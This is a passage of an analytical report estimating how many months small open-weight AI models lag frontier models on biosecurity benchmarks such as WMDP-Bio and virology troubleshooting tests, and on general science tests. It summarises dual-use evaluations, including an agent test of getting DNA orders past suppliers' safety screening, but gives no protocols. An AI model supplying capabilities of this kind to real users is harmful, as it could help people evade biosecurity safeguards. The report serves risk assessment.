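| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | January 2025 | 14 billion | 75.7% | *Reasoning Model Unlearning* | Final answer of a reasoning model |
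| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | March 2025 | 4 billion | 63.9% | O'Brien and colleagues | Four options shown in the prompt |

The results table in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* is headed only "WMDP", but the two scores are almost certainly for the biology set. They correspond exactly to 787 and 964 correct answers out of 1,273, the number of questions in that set. They would also be implausibly high for the whole benchmark, where GPT-4's scores in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry average only about 63%.

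Newer models reach the same WMDP-Bio score with fewer parameters. Gemma-3 4B matches Zephyr-7B, which was released 17 months earlier and has nearly twice as many parameters. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student matches Yi-34B, released 14 months earlier, with well under half the parameters. At those rates, the size needed for a given score halves about every 21 months for the first pair and every 11 months for the second. The "Densing Law" halving time for standard benchmarks is 3.5 months, while Bojie Li's test of obscure facts showed almost no improvement at a fixed size. WMDP-Bio seems to lie in between, as expected for a test of fairly well-documented specialist knowledge. However, two pairs of models tested by different groups are weak evidence for a rate, and other pairs would give different numbers.

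Scores at a fixed size have also improved unevenly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored almost nine points more than Zephyr-7B, a model of similar size released nine months earlier. The later models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Much of this variation probably comes from the amount and quality of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and deliberately stopped once it had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. It scored 52.8%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, on about 27 times as much text, and it scored almost 20 points higher. A small model can therefore store a larger share of the needed facts (F in the previous section's simple model) without being any bigger.

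Specialised training might also raise F, but in the one example here, the biomedical version of Llama 3 8B scored 69.0%, three points below Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The comparison is loose because the biomedical model was built on the older Llama 3, and medical text may have little to do with the questions in WMDP-Bio.

Within one model family, larger models still score much higher. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that unmodified Llama 3 models' scores on WMDP-Bio ranged from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. After correction for guessing, the scores rise from 40% to 80%, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase in size. Bojie Li's line for obscure facts rises by 16 points for the same increase. The two tests have quite different questions, and the Llama slope is calculated from two rounded numbers,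 but we would expect similar slopes if WMDP-Bio is largely a test of recall.

### How close might a newer small model be?

None of these scores comes from a recent model near the top of the small range, but they allow a rough estimate of how a 32-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model would have scored. Linear interpolation between the 8-billion-parameter model's 72.4% and the 405-billion-parameter model's 85%, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives about 77%, which is about five points below GPT-4.

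More training text could supply the remaining five points. From O'Brien and colleagues' model to Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose by about 14 points for every tenfold increase in text. At that rate, five more points would take about 36 trillion tokens, or 2.4 times as much text as Meta used for Llama. Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, though not all of them were text.

The estimate mixes scores from different testers. It also assumes that extra text keeps raising scores at the same rate, which is doubtful when the remaining questions are harder. The estimate makes it plausible that a small model would match GPT-4 by 2025 or 2026, but it doesn't show which model was first or when.

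### Biology questions in general knowledge tests

Li and colleagues also reported separate biology scores from MMLU, a general test with four-option questions on 57 subjects. They used it to check that unlearning left harmless knowledge alone. Before any unlearning, the scores were:

| Model | MMLU college biology | MMLU virology | WMDP-Bio, first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.3% | 52.4% | 65.5% |
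| Yi-34B | 88.2% | 56.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 | 93.9% | 58.2% | 81.6% |

Neither small model matched GPT-4 on either MMLU subject. Yi-34B came within two points in virology but trailed by almost six in college biology, about the same gap as on WMDP-Bio.

The near-match in virology is weak evidence of how much virology the models know. All three scored between 52% and 58%, even though their college biology scores spanned almost 29 points. GPT-4 did far worse in virology than in college biology, possibly because some virology questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Such questions would lower a strong model's score and narrow the gap between models.

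Ho and Berg chart scores on the biology parts of GPQA and MMLU, among other tests. AI systems mostly scored below human experts on these tests in early 2023 and clearly above them later. But GPQA Diamond has too few biology questions to show which small model first matched GPT-4. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, suits this comparison better because it has several hundred biology questions, most with ten options.

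### Did reasoning training help?

If WMDP-Bio depends more on stored facts than GPQA Diamond does, reasoning training should raise WMDP-Bio scores less. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with the version DeepSeek distilled from R1 would test this.

On GPQA Diamond, distillation cut the model's wrong answers by nearly a third. The same proportional cut on WMDP-Bio would raise its score from 72.4% to about 81%, almost level with GPT-4. But *Reasoning Model Unlearning* reports a score of 61.8%, more than ten points below that of Meta's own version.

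It would be a mistake to conclude that distillation destroyed a tenth of the model's knowledge. The two WMDP-Bio scores come from different testers, and the procedure in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* seems to have undersold the distilled models:

- On GPQA Diamond, it gave the 8-billion-parameter student 38.9% and the 14-billion-parameter one 50.0%, both nine or ten points below DeepSeek's own figures.
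- On MMLU as a whole, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 53.0%, whereas Li and colleagues had measured 58.1% for the older and slightly smaller Zephyr-7B.

If the procedure inflated the number of wrong answers on WMDP-Bio by the same proportion as on GPQA Diamond, the smaller student's adjusted score is about 68%, still below that of Meta's version of the same model. The larger student's adjusted score is about 80%, close enough to GPT-4's that the remaining gap could be noise. The conclusion that small models had not caught up by January 2025 therefore depends partly on how the testers ran these two models. The finding that reasoning training produced no large gain is better supported, at least for the Llama student.

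Other kinds of training after pretraining barely change WMDP-Bio scores either. Tulu-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained differently from the same pretrained base, and they score within three points of each other. O'Brien and colleagues tested two other models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. Gemma-3 4B rose from 61.0% to 63.9%, and OLMo-2 7B fell from 67.3% to 66.4%. When the researchers gave their own model extra practice in answering test questions, its score on a stricter subset of WMDP-Bio rose by only two points. Models seem to acquire most of what the test measures during pretraining.

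In the same study, O'Brien and colleagues tested the role of stored facts more directly by training a second version of their model after filtering much of the text on dual-use biology from its training data. This version scored 33.9% on the stricter subset, compared with 43.6% for the unfiltered version. Its MMLU score was only one point lower, so removing the facts lowered the hazard score while leaving general ability almost intact.

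The way the questions were written may explain these results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that memorised facts may matter especially in the biology part, because its writers based many questions on open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* notes that answers in fields such as biology often need little extended reasoning.

### What the students wrote before answering

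The written reasoning of DeepSeek's student models gives a rough idea of what better reasoning alone could achieve. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether each student's reasoning on the test questions contained anything useful, such as a relevant fact, a correct ground for rejecting an option or support for the right answer. o3-mini found something useful in 72.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter student and 86.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

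Suppose that the student has the facts it needs whenever its reasoning contains something useful, and has to guess otherwise. With perfect reasoning, its score would be:

best score = u + 0.25 × (1 − u)

Here u is the share of questions with useful reasoning. The result is about 79% for the 8-billion-parameter student and 90% for the 14-billion-parameter one. On these assumptions, better reasoning alone would not be enough for the smaller model to reach GPT-4's 82.2%, but the larger one could score well above it.

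Both ceilings are uncertain. They may be too high, because a relevant fact does not always settle the question, or too low, because a model may know things it never writes down. Still, the 14-billion-parameter student appears to have had more of the necessary knowledge than its 75.7% score reflects. Reasoning training may therefore still improve WMDP-Bio scores for a model of that size, even if it had no measurable effect on the smaller one.

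The same 14-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning counts for more, but at best matched it on WMDP-Bio, where the answer depends mainly on having read the right papers. By Epoch AI's figures, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 32% on GPQA Diamond. The lowest of the three scores that testers have given the student is at least 16 points higher. On WMDP-Bio, the student scored 6.5 points below GPT-4, or about two points below after the adjustment for the test procedure.

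## Do they also match older frontier models on laboratory troubleshooting?

By August 2026 a small model had matched OpenAI's o3 on VCT, SecureBio's test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. o3 led that test when it came out in April 2025. The main evidence is a table in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for an open-weight model that NVIDIA (2026) dates to 10 August 2026. Muse Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters, and Meta tested it alongside two models of about the same size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

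In the same table, Muse Glimmer scored 86.5% on WMDP-Bio, Gemma 4 85.9% and Qwen3.6 84.8%, all above the 82.2% that Li and colleagues measured for GPT-4. VCT, which depends more on bench experience, is a harder test of whether small models catch up with older frontier models.

### The frontier's path on VCT

SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% in spring 2025, and o3 reached 43.8% soon afterwards. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. All these scores are for the full set of 322 questions, images included.

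Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, from June 2026, adds scores for four closed models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9%, GPT-5.4 49.5%, Muse Spark 49.7% and Muse Spark Contemplating 51.9%. The last score is almost the same as GPT-5.5's.

Frontier scores rose ten points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, but only eight in the following year. Because progress has slowed, a small model that trails by a few points today may be many months behind.

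Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no reasoning training, so such training cannot explain how AI first outscored the virologists. SecureBio attributes the result to breadth of knowledge, since a large model is trained on scattered papers, forums and patents from the whole field, while each virologist knows a few techniques well. If that is right, VCT depends heavily on stored knowledge, where small models are weakest.

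### Three small models and their frontier counterparts

Each of the three small models scored within a point of an earlier frontier model.

| Small model | VCT, tested by Meta | Earlier frontier model | VCT, tested by SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.5% | o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 37.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% |

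Gemma 4 scores 0.3 points below o3, so strictly it does not match it. But the gap is well within the margin of error, which is about five points for a score near 43% on 322 questions. Gemma 4 also scores well above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is only slightly older than o3.

The two columns come from different testers, which matters more. Meta does not specify in its model card whether it gave the models the images. All three can process them, but if Meta used only the text questions, Gemma 4 and o3 answered different sets of questions, and the match is unproven.

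Meta and Reflection AI both tested Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from Moonshot AI, which allows a partial check on whether their procedures give similar results. On SecureBio's molecular biology test (MBCT), Kimi K3 scored 58.9% in Meta's testing and 59.3% in Reflection AI's. On the human pathogen test (HPCT), it scored 59.6% and 60%. The two procedures therefore seem to give very similar results on tests without images. On VCT, Meta measured 48.0% and Reflection AI 50.5%, but Reflection AI used only the text questions from the newer version, so the two figures should not be expected to agree.

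Muse Glimmer was the only small model among the 13 that Reflection AI tested. No model scored below 43.2% on MBCT or 48.3% on HPCT, so Muse Glimmer did at least that well. A second tester has therefore confirmed that a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card beats the typical expert on both tests. Meta's own MBCT figure for Muse Glimmer is slightly lower, at 41.5%.

General science scores would not have predicted the VCT results, so a lag measured on GPQA Diamond is a poor guide to the lag on VCT. The three small models score between 83.5% and 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, but their VCT scores span ten points. Gemma 4 has the highest VCT score of the three but the lowest score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, at 89.2% against about 94% for the others.

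**Few biology results have been published for models of this size, which limits every estimate of the lag.** Three VCT scores from one developer, all reported in the same month, cannot show when small models first reached each level. A small model may have matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet long before August 2026 without anyone publishing the score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured how far open models lag in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both are far too large to count as small, and hacking requires different knowledge from laboratory troubleshooting.

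### How much of the teacher's skill survives?

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark and has published biology scores for both, so comparing them shows which skills Muse Glimmer kept. The table also includes Gemma 4 and two closed models that were at the frontier in early 2026. All the scores come from Meta.

| Test | Muse Glimmer (student) | Muse Spark (teacher) | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
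|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 86.5% | 88.4% | 85.9% | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 87.3% | 75.8% | 77.5% | 89.9% |
| HPCT | 52.3% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| MBCT | 41.5% | 54.4% | 50.6% | 51.9% | 48.0% |
| VCT | 37.0% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 49.5% | 46.9% |

The student trails its teacher by two points on WMDP-Bio, seven on ProtocolQA and 13 on VCT. This broadly fits the earlier argument that distillation transfers reasoning better than rare facts.

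MBCT does not fit this explanation, because textbooks describe its routine techniques at length, yet Muse Glimmer lost as much there as on VCT. Size cannot be the whole explanation either, since Gemma 4 is about as large and scored nine points higher. Meta built Muse Glimmer to use tools and complete long tasks on a home computer, and may have devoted less of its training to biology.

The small loss on HPCT is also unexpected, because practical work with dangerous pathogens is at least as specialised as the work in VCT. The current version of HPCT has only 100 questions, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. Muse Spark also scored poorly on it for a frontier model, seven points below GPT-5.4, so its student model had a lower score to match.

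On two of the tests, the small models are roughly level with leading closed models from the same year. Gemma 4 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on MBCT, and Muse Glimmer scored higher than GPT-5.4 on ProtocolQA, though both leads are within the margin of error (Meta's version of ProtocolQA has only 82 questions). But on HPCT, the best small model trails GPT-5.4 by nine points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by ten.

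GPT-5.4's score of 63.0% on HPCT calls for caution, because the model refused 35% of the questions when SecureBio tested it. If every refusal counted as wrong, the model would have needed to get 97% of the remaining questions right to reach that score, and no model comes close to doing so. Meta must therefore have left out refusals or used a version that refused less.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

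The best-documented biology tests of an open-weight model date from a year earlier. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger one, with 5.1 billion active per token. The larger model needs a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it is not a small model in the sense used here. The smaller one has 20.9 billion parameters and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

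OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's updated R1 (R1-0528), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Four of the tests concern laboratory work. OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to cover things known only to people who work in the field or have tried a protocol themselves.

| Test | Format | Human baseline | Where the models scored |
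|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions from SecureBio) | Multiple choice | 40%, average | All above the baseline |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63%, expert at the 80th percentile; 80%, expert consensus | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| ProtocolQA, rewritten (108 questions) | Short written answer | 42%, median expert; 54%, consensus | All below 42% |
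| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | Short written answer | 36.4%, expert at the 80th percentile | All below the baseline |

o3 had the highest score on all four. The virology questions are a forerunner of VCT with a different human baseline, so nobody should read a score on them as a VCT score.

Question format affected scores more than the choice of model did. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, every model beat a strong expert. When the models had to find the fault in a protocol and describe the fix in their own words, all of them, including o3, scored below the median expert. Meta's ProtocolQA scores of 69% to 80% for small models come from the multiple-choice version, so they do not show that small models outperform the experts whom OpenAI's models could not match.

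No open-weight model led on every test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's companion paper, found that on most of the biology tests at least one of the three rivals matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b running without web access. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss-120b was clearly ahead of all three. The benchmark's protocols are not online, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, so its numbers differ slightly from those in the model card.

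OpenAI also fine-tuned a version to estimate the worst case. Even that version scored below o3 on almost every internal biology test and did not reach the level OpenAI classes as High risk.

SecureBio then tested the worst-case version on VCT, HPCT, MBCT and World-Class Biology. On average it scored about the same as o3, and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. The comparison with R1-0528 is uncertain because the browsing software may not have suited that model. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's wider assessment, which included agent tasks and conversations with experts, placed the worst-case version below o3 in reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, but they were competitive with the worst-case version in OpenAI's follow-up tests.

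By August 2025, four months after o3's release, large open-weight models scored close to o3 on some of these tests. Gemma 4, which has about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, reached o3's VCT score no later than August 2026.

OpenAI also had the model answer the tacit-knowledge questions many times and took the most common answer. This did not raise the score, although the same method had greatly helped DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model in mathematics. Repeated guessing does not make up for not knowing how a technique behaves at the bench.

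### What OpenAI published on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI ran its biology tests only on the larger model, so neither document has biology results for the smaller one, which fits on a gaming graphics card. The general scores in the model card give a rough idea of how it might compare. OpenAI measured these at the highest reasoning setting and without tools, except for SimpleQA, where it specifies only that the models could not browse the web.

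| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 42.5% | 57.6% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 6.7% | 16.8% |

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, nearly matches gpt-oss-120b in mathematics but answers well under half as many obscure factual questions correctly. OpenAI attributes its weaker GPQA and SimpleQA results to its size. The gap would probably be much wider on VCT than in mathematics, though how much wider is a guess. The smaller model equals the 71.5% that DeepSeek's original R1, a model 32 times its size, scored on GPQA Diamond. Relying on that score alone would overestimate its knowledge of virology.

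### Large open-weight models in 2026

The newest results for large open models help to separate the effect of open weights from the effect of size. On the text-only questions from the newer VCT, Reflection AI found that GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, followed by Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling at 55.5%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third at 52%, so Muse Glimmer scored below 52%.

GLM-5.2's score of 56.4% and GPT-5.5's 52.0% do not establish that open models have taken the lead, because GPT-5.5 answered the older version of the test, including its images, and the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

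The other three SecureBio tests have no images, which makes them safer for comparing open and closed models. GPT-5.5's scores come from SecureBio, and the open models' scores from Reflection AI:

- On MBCT, Kimi K3 scored 59.3% and GPT-5.5 56.2%.
- On HPCT, Beam scored 61% and GPT-5.5 64.7%. Reflection AI used a release from July 2026, three months after SecureBio's test, so the questions may not be identical.
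- On World-Class Biology, Kimi K3 scored 47.9% and GPT-5.5 53.2%. Each tester had its own way of grading the written answers.

Open models were therefore slightly ahead on routine laboratory techniques and slightly behind on pathogen work and rare expertise. GPT-5.2, an older closed model, scored higher still on World-Class Biology, correctly answering 56.2% of the questions it agreed to answer. Even the large open models had not matched it on this test, which is the one where small models are expected to catch up last.

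The ranking among open models also changes from test to test. Beam came first on HPCT, joint third on VCT and eighth on both MBCT and World-Class Biology. The top five on HPCT were within one point of each other, which is effectively a tie on a 100-question test, so HPCT no longer separates the best open models.

### Agent tests

All the tests so far consist of questions. In an agent test, the model uses tools on a computer to carry out a task over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can order and join, write code for a robot that joins them, and get a DNA order past suppliers' safety checks. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success, and exclude refusals.

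| | DNA design | Robot code | Supplier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Both open-weight models beat the experts on all three tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4 on two, but trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on all three. Kimi K2.5 is a very large model, and the name Qwen3.5 covers several sizes, so the table doesn't clearly show how small models perform.

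The human scores are low partly because the experts had to write code, and some lost points for programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that a biologist would normally design DNA with a dedicated program or by hand. The robot task does carry over to the laboratory, at least in a small trial. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code for a real robot, corrected it after seeing the error messages, and assembled the DNA in all three attempts.

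Reflection AI's results suggest that open models have improved quickly at DNA design. Reflection AI gave the same 13 models ten sequences and counted an attempt as a pass only if it met every requirement. GLM-5.2, Inkling and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed every time, while Beam passed 23 of its 28 completed attempts.

A small model's rank on question tests may not predict its rank on agent tests. Muse Glimmer scores lower than Gemma 4 on VCT, HPCT and MBCT, but in Meta's tests it beats Gemma 4 by 13 points at answering questions through web research and by 21 points on a test of tool use.

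## How many months is the lag?

On GPQA Diamond, small models have taken between four months and a little over a year to match a frontier model. On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, the best estimate is 9 to 17 months. GPT-4's score on WMDP-Bio took somewhere between two and three years. The same subtraction gives the lag on every test:

lag(s) = t_small(s) − t_frontier(s)

Here s is a score, and the two t terms are the release dates of the first small open-weight model and the first frontier model to reach that score. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement instead would add four months to any lag behind o3.

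If no small model has reached the frontier model's score yet, the lag is at least the time from the frontier model's release to the latest date with available small-model scores.

### GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's table has enough dated scores to work through the calculation. Each frontier model below set a new record on the test.

| Frontier model | Score | First small model to match it | Lag in months |
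|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | 35% | Gemma 2 27B, 36% (June 2024) | 11.5 |
| GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) | 42% | Qwen2.5 32B, 47% (September 2024) | 10.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 47% | Qwen2.5 32B, 47% (September 2024) | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49% | QwQ-32B-Preview, 56% (November 2024) | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 54% | QwQ-32B-Preview, 56% (November 2024) | 5.3 |
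| o1-mini (September 2024) | 60% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 62% (January 2025) | 4.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 75% | None by August 2025 | Over 8 |

The lag seems to shrink steadily, from more than 11 months to about four, until o1, where it is at least eight. Some of the shrinkage is real, because reasoning training spread to small models very quickly. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview only 11 weeks after o1-mini. But a lag can be measured exactly only once a small model has caught up, so an average over the completed rows leaves out the scores that are proving hardest to match. The six completed rows average 7.4 months. Counting o1 as eight months would raise that only slightly, but nobody could know in August 2025 how much longer its lag would run.

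o1 also shows how much depends on the score one picks. It beat o1-mini by 15 points, or 13 on o1-mini's high setting, so it was the first model to reach every score from 63% to 75%. Small models then climbed through that range one step at a time. LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B reached 66% after 3.4 months, Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus 69% after 4.8 months, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B 74% after 7.3 months. All three lags are behind the same frontier model.

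EXAONE 4.0 scored one point below o1, a gap of two questions out of 198. The margin of error for scores at that level is about six points, so a reader could count the two as a match, which would make the lag 7.3 months instead of "over 8".

### The series in 2026

Small models have since passed o1. Gemma 4 31B, which Epoch AI dates to 2 April 2026, scored at least 83.5% in the table Meta published with Muse Glimmer. That puts the lag behind o1 at 8 to 16 months. The range is wide because dated small-model scores are lacking for the autumn and winter in between.

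Gemma 4 also passed the 83% that o3 scored. The first frontier model at that level was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84% in March 2025, so the lag for a score of 83% was at most 12.3 months. Grok 4, from xAI, scored 87% in July 2025. The best of the three small models in Meta's table had reached only 85.7% by August 2026, so the lag for a score of 87% is at least 13 months, though the gap between the two scores is again within the margin of error.

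The four-month lag of early 2025 therefore looks like a low point rather than a trend to extrapolate. Small models caught up unusually fast just after reasoning training appeared, when a single new technique could add 10 or 20 points. Scores above 85% are also close to the top of the test, where each further point takes longer to gain.

The lag can differ by months depending on whose test scores are used. Epoch AI lists gpt-oss-20b at 62% on GPQA Diamond, whereas OpenAI reports 71.5% at the highest reasoning setting. Li estimates from the published scores of 30 open-weight models that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about two points a month at a fixed model size. At that rate, the 9.5-point gap equals almost five months of progress. Epoch AI's 2025 scores for small models come mostly from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the 2026 scores come from a developer's table. Developers' figures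 tend to be slightly higher, so the 2026 lags are more likely to be too short than too long.

### Epoch AI's estimate for one graphics card

Epoch AI's own answer, published in August 2025, is that models running on one consumer card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Its method differs from the row-by-row subtraction. The researchers took the best small models and the best frontier models over time, fitted a straight line to each group's scores, and measured the average distance between the two lines. They did this for four measures:

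| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, a ranking based on users' votes | 12.4 months |

A line smooths out the jumps that make individual rows erratic. The GPQA figure agrees with the average of the six completed rows above, which is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because both use the same scores. The first three measures also confirm one another less strongly than they seem to, because the composite index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

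The lag was about five months longer on LM Arena, where users compare models' answers to their own questions, than on set tests. However, small models' ratings on LM Arena were rising faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

Epoch AI based its size limit on the graphics card's memory. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for the rounded weights, 6.6 gibibytes for 8,000 tokens of context, and 2 gibibytes for overhead. This gave limits of about 27 billion parameters for NVIDIA's older RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 limit is slightly looser than the 35 billion used here, but no model in the lag table has between 35 and 40 billion parameters.

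That ceiling can be too high for reasoning models. They often write around 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the memory needed for working text would then grow to 15 gibibytes. On the same assumptions, an RTX 5090 has room for only about 25 billion parameters. To fit the 32-billion-parameter models that set most of the small-model records, owners would have to compress the working memory or move part of the model to slower memory. Both are possible, with some loss of speed or accuracy.

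### Open models of any size

A small open-weight model is also an open-weight model, so the lag splits into two parts:

small-model lag = lag of the first open model of any size + time to shrink it

This is true by definition if all the dates refer to the same score on the same test. The second part can be zero. DeepSeek released its 32-billion-parameter distilled model on the same day as R1, so open models passed o1-mini's 60% and became small enough to run on a gaming card at the same time.

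The first part of the lag has been short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the May estimate, the average gap was eight points on that index.

Four months may be a little low. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an eight-point gap equals nearly seven months. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models of spring 2026, scored 151.6 on 20 April, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. A fair estimate of the lag is four to seven months.

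Tests of hacking skill give similar or longer lags. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for 2026, having measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In its 2026 results, GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short, self-contained tasks and by almost seven on long simulated attacks, although AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, which are useful here mainly as evidence that the lag varies by subject, even for the largest open models.

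The capabilities index also gives a rough measure of the second part. Epoch AI scores Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, released in February 2026, at 144.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, so the small-model lag was about 11 months. Subtracting the four to seven months for large open models leaves four to seven months for the shrinking.

The small model's index score is uncertain, with a range of 141 to 151, and the hosted version may differ from the downloadable one. Still, the 11-month lag on this broad index is closer to the 2026 GPQA lags than to the four-month lag of early 2025.

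### How fast the required size falls

The time needed for shrinking depends on how quickly developers learn to reach a given score with fewer parameters. If the required size halves every h months, then:

shrinking time = h × log₂(N_large / N_small)

N_large is the size of the open model that first reached the score, and N_small is the size limit. Two research groups have estimated h from general benchmarks, using very different methods, and got almost the same number.

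Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, downloaded scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. Puri averaged each model's results on six tests, including GPQA, and dated each model by the first upload of its configuration file. For a given average score and date, Puri took the 25th percentile of the sizes of all models that had exceeded that score by then. For an average score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. A tenfold fall is 3.3 halvings, so the halving time h is about 3.6 months. The trend was similar for each of the six tests.

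The 25th percentile is an odd choice for this purpose because it shows the size of a fairly small successful model rather than the smallest size that could succeed. It also depends on what people upload, so many variants of one good small model would lower it even if nobody had improved the technique. The leaderboard also closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so Puri's "past year" mostly covers 2024, before small reasoning models were common.

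The other estimate is the "Densing Law" mentioned earlier. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as follows:

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. To find it, the researchers trained a family of small reference models on varying amounts of text and fitted a curve that estimates prediction error from model size and amount of training data. They then fitted a second curve to finished models, which converts that error into a benchmark score. Using both curves in reverse, they can convert any model's score into an effective size.

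A model with 4 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would. Xiao and colleagues found roughly that density for the best models of 2024. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1.

The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months across 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives 3.5 months for a later version of the analysis, with 51 models, covering February 2023 to April 2025. Doubling the density halves the model size needed for the same score, so this doubling time is h.

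The Densing Law paper fits its first curve to reference models with at most 0.8 billion parameters, then extrapolates to models hundreds of times larger. It also acknowledges that some developers had trained on material resembling the test questions, which would inflate density. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reran an early version of Li's study of factual recall, call the paper very suspect but do not explain why. Puri's similar result from a different method is some reassurance, but both results rely on popular public benchmarks, so training on material resembling the questions could have distorted both.

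Xiao and colleagues also found that compressing a model usually doesn't raise its density. They compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger originals, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of DeepSeek's student models, because the study covered only pretrained base models, and DeepSeek did its distillation during later fine-tuning.

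#### The rate depends on the test

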